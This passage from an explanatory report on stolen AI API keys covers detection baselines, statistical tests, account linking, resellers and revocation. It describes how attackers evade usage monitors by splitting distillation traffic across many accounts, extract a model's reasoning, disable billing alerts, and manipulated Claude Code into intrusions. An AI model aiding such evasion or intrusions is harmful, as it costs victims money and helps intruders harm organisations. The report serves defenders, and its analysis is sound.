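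The mixture of models, regions and request sizes suggested to CrowdStrike that the intruder was passing on requests from paying customers. There were also tiny requests, often a single token long and mostly to one large model in one region, which CrowdStrike thinks the intruder used to check that the service still worked. An itemised bill might show the unusual range of models and regions, but the checks would be too cheap to notice, since a million one-token inputs cost $3 at $3 per million tokens.

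A bill also wouldn't show whether an attack was this kind of resale or was meant to hurt the victim. CrowdStrike uses the term "cost harvesting" for deliberately driving up a company's AI use to cause financial harm. In both cases the company is billed for the same tokens at the same prices, as it would be if a faulty program kept repeating a request or an employee started a large, legitimate project.

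### Flat fees

Some customers pay a fixed fee regardless of usage. Tom's Hardware notes that people with a personal Gemini plan cannot run up more than their monthly fee, because Google limits their usage instead. Their bill is the same whether the plan sat idle or was used to its limit, so it cannot reveal a thief, though the owner might notice one by reaching the limit unexpectedly early.

Large companies can be in the same position when they reserve a fixed amount of a provider's capacity in advance. Nambi confirms that Google keeps charging the agreed rate for such commitments even when a spend cap has stopped other use. A thief who stays within spare reserved capacity adds little or nothing to the invoice. Google Cloud also excludes subscriptions from its spend caps. In all these arrangements, the customer needs a count of requests or tokens to detect use that doesn't change the bill.

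### Rented and owned GPUs

Hosts that rent out GPUs for running open-weight models usually charge by time, so the bill is roughly the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours and the hourly price. A machine with eight GPUs, the fewest that Bollinger and colleagues' interviewee thought a frontier-capable system would need, costs $576 a day at an assumed $3 per GPU per hour. The example agent would cost $150 or less a day at the token prices assumed earlier, so renting would save its operator money only if a smaller machine were enough or if other work shared the GPUs.

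The rental charge does not depend on the agent's activity. The operator would pay for all 24 hours of the day even if the machine were busy for only nine, or if the agent made no requests at all. The bill therefore puts an upper limit on the amount of inference, because a machine of known speed can process only so many tokens in the hours billed, but it does not show that any inference took place.

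A charge for GPUs is also weak evidence that inference took place, because the same GPUs could train a model or render a film. CrowdStrike describes a criminal who broke into a US technology company's cloud account in January 2026 and started machines across several regions to mine cryptocurrency worth about $41,000. The company would have good reason to investigate charges for machines that nobody there had ordered, but the charges would look much the same if the criminal had been running a language model.

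Hard caps help less with rented machines than with token charges. Google Cloud's spend caps apply to a short list of services, including the Gemini API, and do not pause rented machines that are already running. A company could have a strict cap on its Gemini use while an intruder rents GPUs through the same account. To notice the intruder, the company would have to rely on alerts and cost reports, which have longer delays, or on the host's record of which machines are running.

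An operator who owns the machine pays for it once and has no token or rental charges. The purchase record shows at most how much computing the machine could do. The only regular bill that changes with use is for electricity, and it usually covers everything else in the building. Moving the example agent to its operator's own machine looks the same on the provider's bill as shutting it down.

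## How is abnormal usage told from normal usage?

To recognise abnormal usage, a defender needs a baseline, a description of normal usage for a key, an account or a whole site. The Mexican software company could have managed without one, because its spending rose nearly 7,000-fold. Smaller changes are harder to spot. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* quotes Crystal Morin of Sysdig, who expects a thief using 2 billion tokens a day to cause a visible spike but thinks lower usage "might fly under the radar". The agent that makes 2,000 requests a day uses 42 million tokens, about 2% of Morin's figure.

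### Building a baseline

A baseline can cover a single key, a user, an application or a site. Narrower baselines are more sensitive. If a thief adds 2,000 requests a day to a key that normally makes 2,000, the key's traffic doubles, but the total for a site that makes 200,000 rises by only 1%. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of commercial AI traffic, traced much of the irregularity in total demand to individual clients, so a total can be erratic even when most keys are steady. Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) recommends giving each workload its own key, partly because unusual use then points to one program.

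The defender also has to choose how much activity to evaluate at once. Lee (2026) argues in *Inference-Layer Security* that a single request carries almost no information, while an account's whole history makes it hard to see when abuse began. Lee's detector evaluates one session at a time, together with averages and totals from the account's previous seven days.

Several features of usage can change when someone steals a key, but each can also change for innocent reasons.

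| Feature | Change that may suggest theft | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Far more requests or tokens than usual | A product launch or a large batch job |
| Time of day | Activity when the key is normally idle | A new overnight job |
| Model | Calls to models the key has never used | An upgrade |
| Region | Calls in several cloud regions | Expansion to a new market |
| Input-output ratio | Short prompts and long answers from a key that usually has the reverse | A new feature that writes reports |
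| Error rate | A burst of failed or refused calls | A faulty software release |
| Network of origin | Calls from a VPN or an unfamiliar host | Travel or a move to new servers |

Other signs of abnormal usage are sometimes more useful than volume. In November 2024, the security company Wiz found an intruder trying to use Bedrock models in several customers' AWS accounts, according to its *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity*. All the model calls Wiz recounts failed, so they would have added nothing to a token count. The intruder stood out by connecting through a commercial VPN and causing a series of errors. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock activity InvokeModel multiple regions* describes a rule that raises an alert when a long-term key calls models in more than one region.

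Two common checks compare new activity with a baseline, one for novelty and one for unusual numbers. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a general security system that uses both, with separate baselines for 16 kinds of behaviour. It raises an alert when a combination appears that never occurred during the learning period, such as a person using a new device, or when a volume is far from its mean. The first check suits models, regions and networks, and the second suits volumes, ratios and error rates.

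The learning period has to be long enough to include regular cycles. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of traffic on Chutes, a platform that runs models for its customers. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) throughout the year, so a baseline learned from Monday to Friday would be wrong for the weekend. Auth0 notes that some companies also have spikes at the end of each month.

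But old data can also mislead, because usage changes. Daily requests on Chutes rose until late summer and autumn 2025 and then declined, while inputs grew longer and outputs shorter. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured how such drift affects detectors applied to real chatbot conversations. Alarm thresholds set once, on early weeks, caused false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. Recalculating the thresholds from the previous eight weeks reduced the rate to 0.7% for one detector, but the rate for the others stayed between 2.9% and 14.2%.

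A new key has no history, so the defender has to compare it with a peer group of similar keys, and the result depends heavily on which peers are chosen. Most of the 314,970 users in Nixon and colleagues' data made few requests and used few models, but a small number made very many requests and used many models. Nixon and colleagues suggest that these could be automated applications, agents or proxy services. The example agent would look very unusual among people who use a chatbot but quite ordinary among other agents. Its ratio of 20 input tokens to each output token is also fairly close to the average on Chutes, which works out at about 14.

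### Three tests on one key

Suppose that a key makes 2,000 requests a day on average, with a standard deviation of 300. The standard deviation is a measure of how far a typical day lies from the average. The simplest test is the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a day's count and the mean:

*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation.

If an API key averages 2,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 300, a day with 3,500 requests has a z-score of (3,500 − 2,000) / 300 = 5. If daily counts followed a bell curve, a score that high would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million days. Extreme days are much more common than that in real usage, but a score of 5 is still worth checking on a key whose usage is usually steady.

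The mean and standard deviation are easy to distort. If one day in a 30-day learning period had 20,000 requests, the mean would rise to 2,600 and the standard deviation to about 3,300. The day with 3,500 requests would then score less than 0.3. A **robust z-score** avoids this by using medians:

robust *z* = (*x* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the daily counts' distances from their own median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable with a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The example key would have a MAD of about 202, so a day of 3,500 requests would again score 5. The single day of 20,000 requests would hardly change the median or the MAD.

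A **seasonal comparison** uses the same formula but takes the median and MAD only from comparable times, such as the last eight Sundays:

seasonal *z* = (*x* − median for that weekday) / (1.4826 × MAD for that weekday).

Suppose the key averages 2,180 requests on weekdays and 1,550 at weekends, and days of the same kind have a standard deviation of 95. Its overall mean and standard deviation are still 2,000 and 300. A Sunday with 2,180 requests has an ordinary z-score of only 0.6, but its seasonal score is (2,180 − 1,550) / 95, or about 6.6. However, eight weeks of data include only eight Sundays, so the estimate is rough until the defender has several months of data.

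None of these tests is good at finding a small, steady increase. If a thief adds 200 requests a day, the average day scores 0.67, well within normal variation. A **cumulative-sum test**, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from day to day:

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *x* − mean − allowance).

The allowance is the amount of excess that the test ignores each day, and the sum can't fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a chosen threshold. With an allowance of 100, days of 2,350, 1,900 and 2,500 requests would take the sum from zero to 250, then 50, then 450. On a normal day the expected change is −100, so the sum usually stays low. If a thief adds 200 requests a day, the expected change is +100, and the sum reaches a threshold of 1,500 after about 15 days. By then the thief has made about 3,000 requests, which would cost $225 at the example agent's uncached price of 7.5 cents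 each.

If each day's usage is independent and follows a bell curve, a threshold of 1,500 gives about one false alarm every 250 days for a key that nobody has stolen, by a standard approximation. Doubling the threshold to 3,000 would reduce false alarms to about one every 21 years, but detection would take about 29 days. A customer with five keys could easily handle the false alarms from the lower threshold, but a provider with a million keys would get about 4,000 a day.

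### Why most alerts are false

Suppose thieves have stolen 100 of a provider's million keys, and the provider runs a daily test that flags 95% of stolen keys and 0.1% of the rest. Each day, the test would produce 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,900), so only about 9% of alerts would be correct. For half to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

The base-rate fallacy is mistaking a low false-alarm rate for a high chance that each alert is true. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces its place in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson and argues that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that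 raised far more false alarms than its developers expected. They only later recognised the base rate as the cause. They recommend accepting the extra alarms and having analysts sort through them, because a stricter detector would miss more attacks. That may be reasonable for one company, but for the provider with a million keys, checking 1,095 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take more than 180 hours of work every day.

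Published test results can hide how often a detector would raise false alarms in real use. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked agents in records of the tools they use. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, far more than any real service would expect. They also tested a detector that ranked a random attack above a random innocent case 88% of the time. When they set the share of attacks at 2%, fewer than 8% of its alerts were correct. Changing only the mixture of innocent cases moved that figure between about 4% and 12%, so a provider can't assume that another provider's results will hold for its own customers.

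### Combining signals

A second signal can make an uncertain alert much more convincing. The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of stolen keys that show the signal / share of innocent keys that show it.

The provider's daily test has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. To combine signals, start with the odds that a random key is stolen and multiply by each ratio in turn:

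odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

The starting odds that a key is stolen are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. The daily test raises them to 0.095 to 1, the same 9% probability as before. Suppose that calls from an unfamiliar network appear for 60% of stolen keys and 2% of innocent ones. Seeing such calls multiplies the odds by 30, to 2.85 to 1, or 74%. If calls from a new region appear for 40% of stolen keys and 4% of innocent ones, seeing those as well multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the probability to 97%.

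This multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within each group, meaning that among stolen keys, and among innocent keys, one signal doesn't make another more or less likely. But a company that moves its program to a new data centre may change network and region on the same day, so the ratio for the region has to come from keys that already show the other two signals. If 60% of the stolen keys and 50% of the innocent keys with those signals have a new region, the ratio is only 1.2, and the probability rises from 74% to 77% instead of to 97%.

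Requests, tokens and cost usually rise together, so alerts on all three are hardly better evidence of theft than an alert on one. Repeated alerts also add little evidence, because a product launch can trigger the volume test every day for a month.

### Launches, contaminated baselines and bursty agents

A product launch might raise the example key's usage from 2,000 to 6,000 requests a day, a z-score of more than 13. That is a real change in usage, but almost every successful launch causes one. If the detection team knows the launch date, it should treat the volume alert as almost no evidence of theft and look at other features. Launch traffic will often come from the company's existing servers and the same program, whereas a thief probably connects from somewhere else.

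Datadog suggests putting legitimate users on a suppression list to stop repeated alerts, but anyone who later steals a suppressed user's key will not trigger the rule either. Raising the expected volume for that key and leaving the other checks on would be safer, although a theft that begins during a launch can still become part of the new baseline.

Abuse can also be present from the start. If a thief already makes 500 of a key's 2,000 daily requests when the learning period begins, every later day will look normal. Medians don't help, because the abuse affects every day. The key's owner could find it by comparing the provider's count with the 1,500 daily calls in the company's own logs. Replacing the key would also reveal the theft, because the daily count would drop by 500. A CUSUM for decreases, with the same allowance and threshold, would catch that drop in about four days.

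In a query-monitoring study, Khilar added simulated abuse to real conversations and increased it slowly over the eight weeks that the detectors used to set their thresholds. The share of weeks in which the detectors succeeded fell from 98% to 32% for one, from 89% to zero for another and from 80% to 2% for a third. Each threshold was meant to exceed 99% of past innocent scores, so once more than 1% of the history contained abuse, the abuse could set the threshold. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of the old baseline beside the updated one. Frozen thresholds become inaccurate as normal usage changes, so a disagreement between the two baselines is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of abuse.

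Agents pose a different problem because their normal work comes in bursts. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of traffic from three agent applications, including 35,037 sessions with a coding agent. The sessions were idle for far longer than they were active. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in coding agents, which make calls in quick succession while using tools, with long gaps while a person reads or thinks.

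The example key is very steady, with a standard deviation of 15% of its mean. *Prism* (2025) found more variation in traffic from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Many models' request rates there had a standard deviation of more than 50% of the mean. Those figures are for models rather than keys, but a bursty agent could plausibly vary as much. If the example key's standard deviation were 1,000, half its mean, a day of 3,500 requests would score only 1.5, and the CUSUM with a threshold of 1,500 would give a false alarm every week or two. METR's staff had similarly learned to discount odd readings because METR's testing was irregular.

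Counting requests over longer periods smooths out some of the variation. If the agent's days are independent, its weekly total has a standard deviation of about 19% of the mean. A week that averages 3,500 requests a day would then score about 4. Busy days often cluster, so the real improvement would be smaller. A weekly test is also useless against short floods, such as the two-minute one that CrowdStrike reported. A rate limit can handle those, leaving the weekly test for slower theft.

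Regular timing is only limited evidence of abnormal usage. In Lee's simulated data, the gaps between a malicious account's requests vary by about 8 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for a heavy but honest user. However, the malicious account sends 95% of its traffic through the API and the honest user only 25%, so the difference in timing may separate programs from people. An honest company's agent could therefore show the same regular timing as the malicious account.

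### Usage spread over many accounts

If someone splits the example agent's work among 40 accounts, each makes only 50 requests a day, which a test on a single account is unlikely to detect. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from Anthropic, describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. The networks' customers include AI developers doing distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of about 24,000 such accounts with more than 16 million exchanges in total, an average of fewer than 700 each.

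To find these accounts, a provider has to look for relationships between them. Each week, the monitor in Khilar's query-monitoring study summarises the topics of each account's prompts and looks for a group of accounts whose topics depart from normal in the same direction. It then compares that group with the most closely coordinated groups of earlier weeks, because innocent users can also ask about similar topics, for example when students have the same homework.

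Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then tested it once on 17 later weeks. The abuse was 50 simulated accounts asking questions from a mathematics dataset. Three versions of the monitor caught it in 86% to 100% of those weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In the development data, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost nothing. A 2% weekly rate for the whole service would mean about one false alarm a year, which is much easier to handle than the false alarms from a daily test on every key.

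But the simulated accounts made up at least 14% of the users in each test. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no version was both accurate and sensitive enough to use, and fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. The monitor also can't distinguish distillation from honest testing. When Khilar simulated customers running a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts, one version raised the alarm in nearly 90% of the later weeks.

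Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, tried request times instead of content. The method depends on the fact that a program usually waits for one answer before it sends the next request. If eight copies of a program share 40 keys, no more than eight keys are ever busy at once, and when one becomes idle another soon becomes busy. The keys take turns in a way that 40 independent customers would not. Khilar measures this with the ratio

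*R* = variance of the total number of active requests / sum of the variances for each key.

Independent keys have an *R* of about 1. If each of the eight copies is busy 80% of the time and picks keys at random, *R* is about 0.2.

The timing method works best after another alarm has identified some of a group's accounts. Starting with 20% of a group, Khilar ranked the other keys on a service by how well their timing fitted the group's. With 20 minutes of data, a randomly chosen member ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time for several kinds of sharing. Some of these tests used artificial groups added to real traffic from Chutes. In the same traffic, Khilar found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be passing on requests in rotation.

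An honest company that spread its work across several keys produced the same pattern and was among the easiest groups to find. Accounts that each handle a separate, steady stream of work leave no pattern, because their records match those of unrelated customers. Timing can therefore show that accounts share software, but a provider needs other evidence before treating them as abusive.

### Results on real usage data

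Lee found no public dataset of AI usage with the abusive activity labelled. Providers have good reasons not to publish one, since it would reveal how much abuse they missed and show attackers which patterns expose them. Khilar's studies come closest to a realistic test because they use real traffic. However, most of the abuse in them is artificial, and the WildChat dataset identifies users only by disguised internet addresses. No published evaluation appears to have measured how well a usage baseline detects confirmed stolen keys among a provider's real customers.

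*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of queries with a reference set of innocent ones. Khilar independently tested this kind of detector in the WildChat experiments, setting it to raise false alarms in 1% of weeks. It raised them in 11.6% of weeks and caught 60% of the simulated mathematics campaigns.

Lee used fully simulated data, so the true answers are known. In the test, 3.2% of sessions were malicious. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Lee's detector caught 99% of them, and 77% of its alerts were correct. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, the rate for stolen keys in the earlier example, only about 1% of its alerts would be correct. The detector was weaker at recognising the type of abuse. For stolen credentials, its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of correct alerts, was 0.45 out of 1.

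Lee then scored the detector against the kind of labels a real security team would have, which arrive late, miss many cases and contain mistakes. The detector seemed to catch only 38% of malicious sessions by those labels. A provider that grades its detector against past suspensions could therefore badly underestimate it, because some apparent false alarms would be abuse that nobody had confirmed.

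Anthropic said in October 2026 that its safeguards against distillation had a false-positive rate below 0.1% and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The newspaper reports no detection rate or independent check. If the figure means that the safeguards flag fewer than one in 1,000 innocent accounts, a service with a million innocent accounts could still flag almost 1,000 of them.

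A customer can get more relevant numbers from its own records. It can estimate the false-alarm rate by running a test over several past months that seem free of theft. It can also add artificial requests to those records to find out how large a theft must be, and how long it must last, before the test detects it.

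## What does cutting off access achieve?

Once a customer or provider decides that usage is abusive, the usual response is revocation, which means disabling a key, an account or a credential. A provider's model answers only requests with valid credentials, so revocation takes effect almost immediately. The agent that makes 2,000 requests a day would fail within a minute of someone disabling its key. How long it stays stopped depends on what else its operator can use.

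### Who can withdraw what

| Target | Who can order it | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The customer or the provider | Other keys on the account, including any that a thief has made |
| Cloud credential | The customer's administrators or the cloud host | Accounts, keys and machines that an intruder created with it |
| Account | The provider | The same person's other accounts |
| Linked group of accounts | The provider | Accounts that the provider failed to link, and accounts elsewhere |
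| Region | The provider, as a rule about whom it serves | Access through resellers |

Putting a new key into a program's settings does not disable the old one, as Menow's *Des accès à l’IA volés puis revendus* points out. A thief can go on using the old key until someone disables it at the provider. A company that has only switched keys may wrongly think it has revoked the old one.

Cloud credentials are harder to cut off because an intruder can use one to create others. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case from a Google report of September 2026. The intruder stole a developer's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub and used it to reach the company's Google Cloud environment. There the intruder switched on Google's Gemini Enterprise service, started new machines, created a service account (an identity for programs) and exported its key. Disabling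 the GitHub token would have closed the original way in but left the new account and machines working.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research and incident-response team, warns that a thief with a privileged developer account can also remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts, so the owner has to restore those protections as well as disable the credentials. Unit 42 recommends replacing long-term keys with short-lived tokens and restricting where credentials work, so that a stolen key is useless on a reseller's servers. These measures limit a theft that nobody has noticed yet, but they help less against an intruder inside the company's own cloud who can request new tokens.

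### How providers link accounts

Disabling one account achieves little if the same operator has hundreds, so providers look for connections between accounts.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators of the campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and says some of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. It also notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center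 of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. The warnings may have mattered as much as the bans, because a ban does not remove an intruder from a network the agent has already entered.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave more detail about linking accounts when it accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude through distillation. The table shows the evidence Anthropic cites for each campaign.

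| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; details attached to requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Details attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request details and shared infrastructure; the timing fitted the company's public product plans |

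Two accounts that share a payment method probably have a common owner or sponsor. Coordinated timing is weaker evidence, because Khilar found the same pattern in an honest company that spread its work over several keys. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped confirm who was responsible. Anthropic expresses high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it has not published the underlying records.

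Linking accounts to each other also doesn't show what each request was for. Anthropic found one reseller's network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Evidence that one operator ran the accounts would justify action against the reseller, but it wouldn't show that every customer was copying Claude.

Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar campaign against Gemini the same month, in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make the model reveal its full reasoning in the user's language. Google thinks the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. The case study gives the number of prompts but not the number of accounts, and it does not explain how Google linked the prompts to each other.

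Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It disables the accounts and projects of people who misuse Gemini, and it also has defences that make the answers less useful for training another model. These defences could be better than a ban when the evidence is uncertain, because an innocent customer would keep some access, though they might get worse answers without knowing why.

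Neither approach can recover answers that a copier has already collected. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which is early for such cases, but a ban at that stage could only limit how much more data MiniMax collected.

### Resellers and Google's November 2026 study

Many people who lose direct access, or never had it, can buy access from a reseller. *The Rise of LLMjacking* (2 November 2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, examines how stolen access reaches this market. Mandiant had responded to several such thefts that year. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), the victims were financial services, retail, technology and transportation organizations in North America, South America and Asia Pacific.

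Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in one day in some incidents. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google as saying that the total at some organisations reached $1 million "before access was revoked". Menow notes that these amounts come from particular cases and are not an average. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that a business can run up $100,000 in minutes, but the Google statements it quotes do not support that speed.

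The study found that some criminals specialise in breaking into companies, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one called Jet Night, which sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concludes from this price difference that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys.

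One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left a victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. That is at least 17 calls a second, and the example agent would need 250 days to make 500,000 calls. If those calls accounted for the whole sum, they cost almost $2 each on average, about 25 times the agent's uncached price of 7.5 cents. Very long prompts to an expensive model could cost that much, but some of the charges may have come from calls outside the eight hours.

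In another case, an attacker registered a domain name that looked like the name of one of a company's internal machines, and used it to pass the company's AI access to a resale operation called newapi.pro. The reseller's customers then used up the company's quota. A defender who saw only the domain name in a log might have mistaken the connection for the company's own traffic.

Unit 42 calls these resellers "transfer stations" and reports that many use the same few open-source programs. These programs pool credentials, as the proxy in Sysdig's case did, and track what each customer owes. Disabling one key doesn't stop the reseller, because the program can switch to another. Unit 42 also found that some customers are ordinary developers looking for cheap access, who risk getting answers from a worse model than they paid for.

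Jet Night provides the best evidence that revocation still hurts resellers. On Telegram, its operators announced several outages, which Google thinks probably happened because victims discovered the theft and revoked their keys. But the repeated outages suggest that the operators found new keys and restored the service each time. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that the average underground price of AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Revocation may have contributed by making working accounts scarcer, although higher demand alone could explain the rise.

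Regional restrictions add to that demand. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it says AI developers there use resellers to get around the rule. Unit 42 also attributes the resale market to regional restrictions and high prices. A regional cut-off therefore makes access less convenient for the people it targets, but companies whose keys the resellers steal pay for some of the resold use.

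### How quickly does a leaked key need to be disabled?

The security company Entro published working AWS keys on GitHub, on the text-sharing site Pastebin and in Reddit forums for developers to see how quickly thieves would find them. Cabra, in *LLMjacking in the Wild*, reports that strangers first tried the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes at the fastest. Most attempts came from automated programs.

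The first calls gathered information without running a model. One intruder asked how much the account was spending, and another made nine requests to find out which models were available. Hundreds of attempts to call models followed, but Entro had restricted the keys so that none could succeed. Cabra does not say how long after publication those attempts began. The 17 minutes is therefore the time before someone tests a key, and charges would probably begin later. Entro does not say how many keys it published, and it has an interest in a dramatic result because it sells protection against leaked keys.

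Several cases show how long abuse can last, although they measure different periods. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the botnet case, in which a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials.

| Case | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Entro's experiment | Publication of a key to the first attempt to use it | 17 minutes on average |
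| Thefts that Unit 42 investigated | Theft of an exposed key to its use by a reseller | Minutes |
| Jet Night's supplier | More than 500,000 calls | Less than 8 hours |
| Botnet | Millions of calls, ending in revocation | About 24 hours |
| Mexican software company | Gemini charges of $82,314 | 48 hours |
| METR | Use of a stolen key | Three weeks |

None of these cases gives the full time from leak to revocation. They are also a biased sample, because a key that its owner disables after five minutes never produces a large bill or a published investigation. The typical time could therefore be much shorter than these cases suggest. But leaked keys that nobody has abused could stay active much longer, since their owners have little reason to look for a leak.

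A person is unlikely to notice a leak and disable the key within nine minutes, so a defender who wants to act before the first probe needs automatic revocation. Leaked keys are fairly easy to find in public code because many have a recognisable format. Google's, for example, begin with "AIza", which a program can search for. Thieves can run the same search, so the result depends on who finds the key first and how quickly the provider acts.

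Automatic revocation is harder when the owner published the key on purpose. *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on public websites in February 2026. Developers had put them there for services such as embedded maps, for which Google treated the keys as billing labels. But if someone later turned on Gemini in the same project, the old key could also call Gemini, and Google gave no warning. Quokka, another company, found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps.

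Disabling one of these keys completely would also break the map. Google told The Hacker News that it had introduced measures "to detect and block leaked API keys that attempt to access the Gemini API". If the block applies only to Gemini, the map can keep working. In its statement, Google did not say how quickly the block takes effect or how many leaked keys it catches.

### Where users go next

A revoked key stops working everywhere it has been copied, including in malware with the key built in. If the malware can't get another key, it loses access to the model, even on machines the defender doesn't know about. A person whose key is revoked can usually regain access another way. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in a large reselling network, a new one takes its place. The company has tightened its checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, which resellers exploited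 most often. This should make each replacement account more expensive, although Anthropic has not published figures showing the effect.

Some operators are ready to change providers before anyone cuts them off. Google found an exposed server that held exploit_agent, a program that compares popular web applications before and after a security update to work out what the update fixed. It then writes an attack on sites that have not installed the update and runs the attack without waiting for a person. Help Net Security reports that the program was connected to several leading commercial models and to local ones. If one provider had disabled the operator's key, the operator could have switched to another, and the local models would still have worked if every provider had cut off access.

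No provider can revoke a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's machine. An operator who switches to one still needs hardware and may have to accept a weaker model. How much capability the operator loses depends on the task. GLM-5.1's score on CyberGym suggests that the loss could be small for finding software flaws. A fraudster who only needs convincing emails might hardly notice the difference.

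If the example agent's operator lost access, a new key from the same provider could restore it in minutes. Switching to another provider might require changing one setting and adding a new payment method. Self-hosting would take longer, especially if the operator had to buy or rent GPUs, but it would remove the threat of another ban.

### Cutting off the wrong customer

Revoking access can disrupt work even when the suspicion is correct. JetStream Security's *LLM keys are getting compromised* describes a company where malware infected a computer on which an employee kept keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Bedrock, including some that belonged to the whole team. The company replaced every AI key that its developers and agents used, which caused a significant loss of productivity. If each program had had its own keys, the company could have replaced only those on the infected computer.

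If someone steals an API key, suspending the whole account would stop the theft, but it would also shut down the products of the account's owner, who is the victim. Disabling only the stolen key is usually fairer if the provider can tell which one it is. If the usage came from the account's owner, disabling a key would achieve little because the owner could make another.

The provider also has to decide whether to act before a person has checked the alert. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being correct. If the provider waits for a check, a thief can cause a loss of *L* in the meantime. If the provider pauses the key first, an innocent customer suffers a cost of *C*. Pausing first costs less on average when

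*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

In the earlier example of a provider with a million keys, about 9% of alerts were correct. Assume that a check takes ten minutes and that a ten-minute pause costs an innocent customer $100. The thief who robbed the Mexican software company spent about $29 a minute. At that rate, checking before pausing would cost an average of $26 per alert (0.09 × $290), while pausing first would cost $91 (0.91 × $100), so the provider should check first. But if the Jet Night supplier ran up the whole $1 million in eight hours, the loss was about $2,080 a minute. Waiting would then cost around $1,900 per alert, and the provider should pause first. An automatic pause makes most sense for sudden, very large increases in spending, even if most of the alerts are false.

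A pause that lasts for days is harder to justify. An innocent customer can appeal to restore access, but the harm grows until someone at the provider deals with the appeal. Providers also have a difficult choice about how much to explain. An honest customer needs to know the reason for a ban to disprove it, but an abusive operator who learns that a shared payment method led to the ban will know what to change next time.

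The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of wrongful suspensions, because some innocent customers will switch providers without appealing. Anthropic's report on the distillation campaigns does not give the number of appeals or mistaken bans. Anthropic later claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but readers can't calculate what share of the banned customers were innocent without also knowing the base rate and the detection rate.

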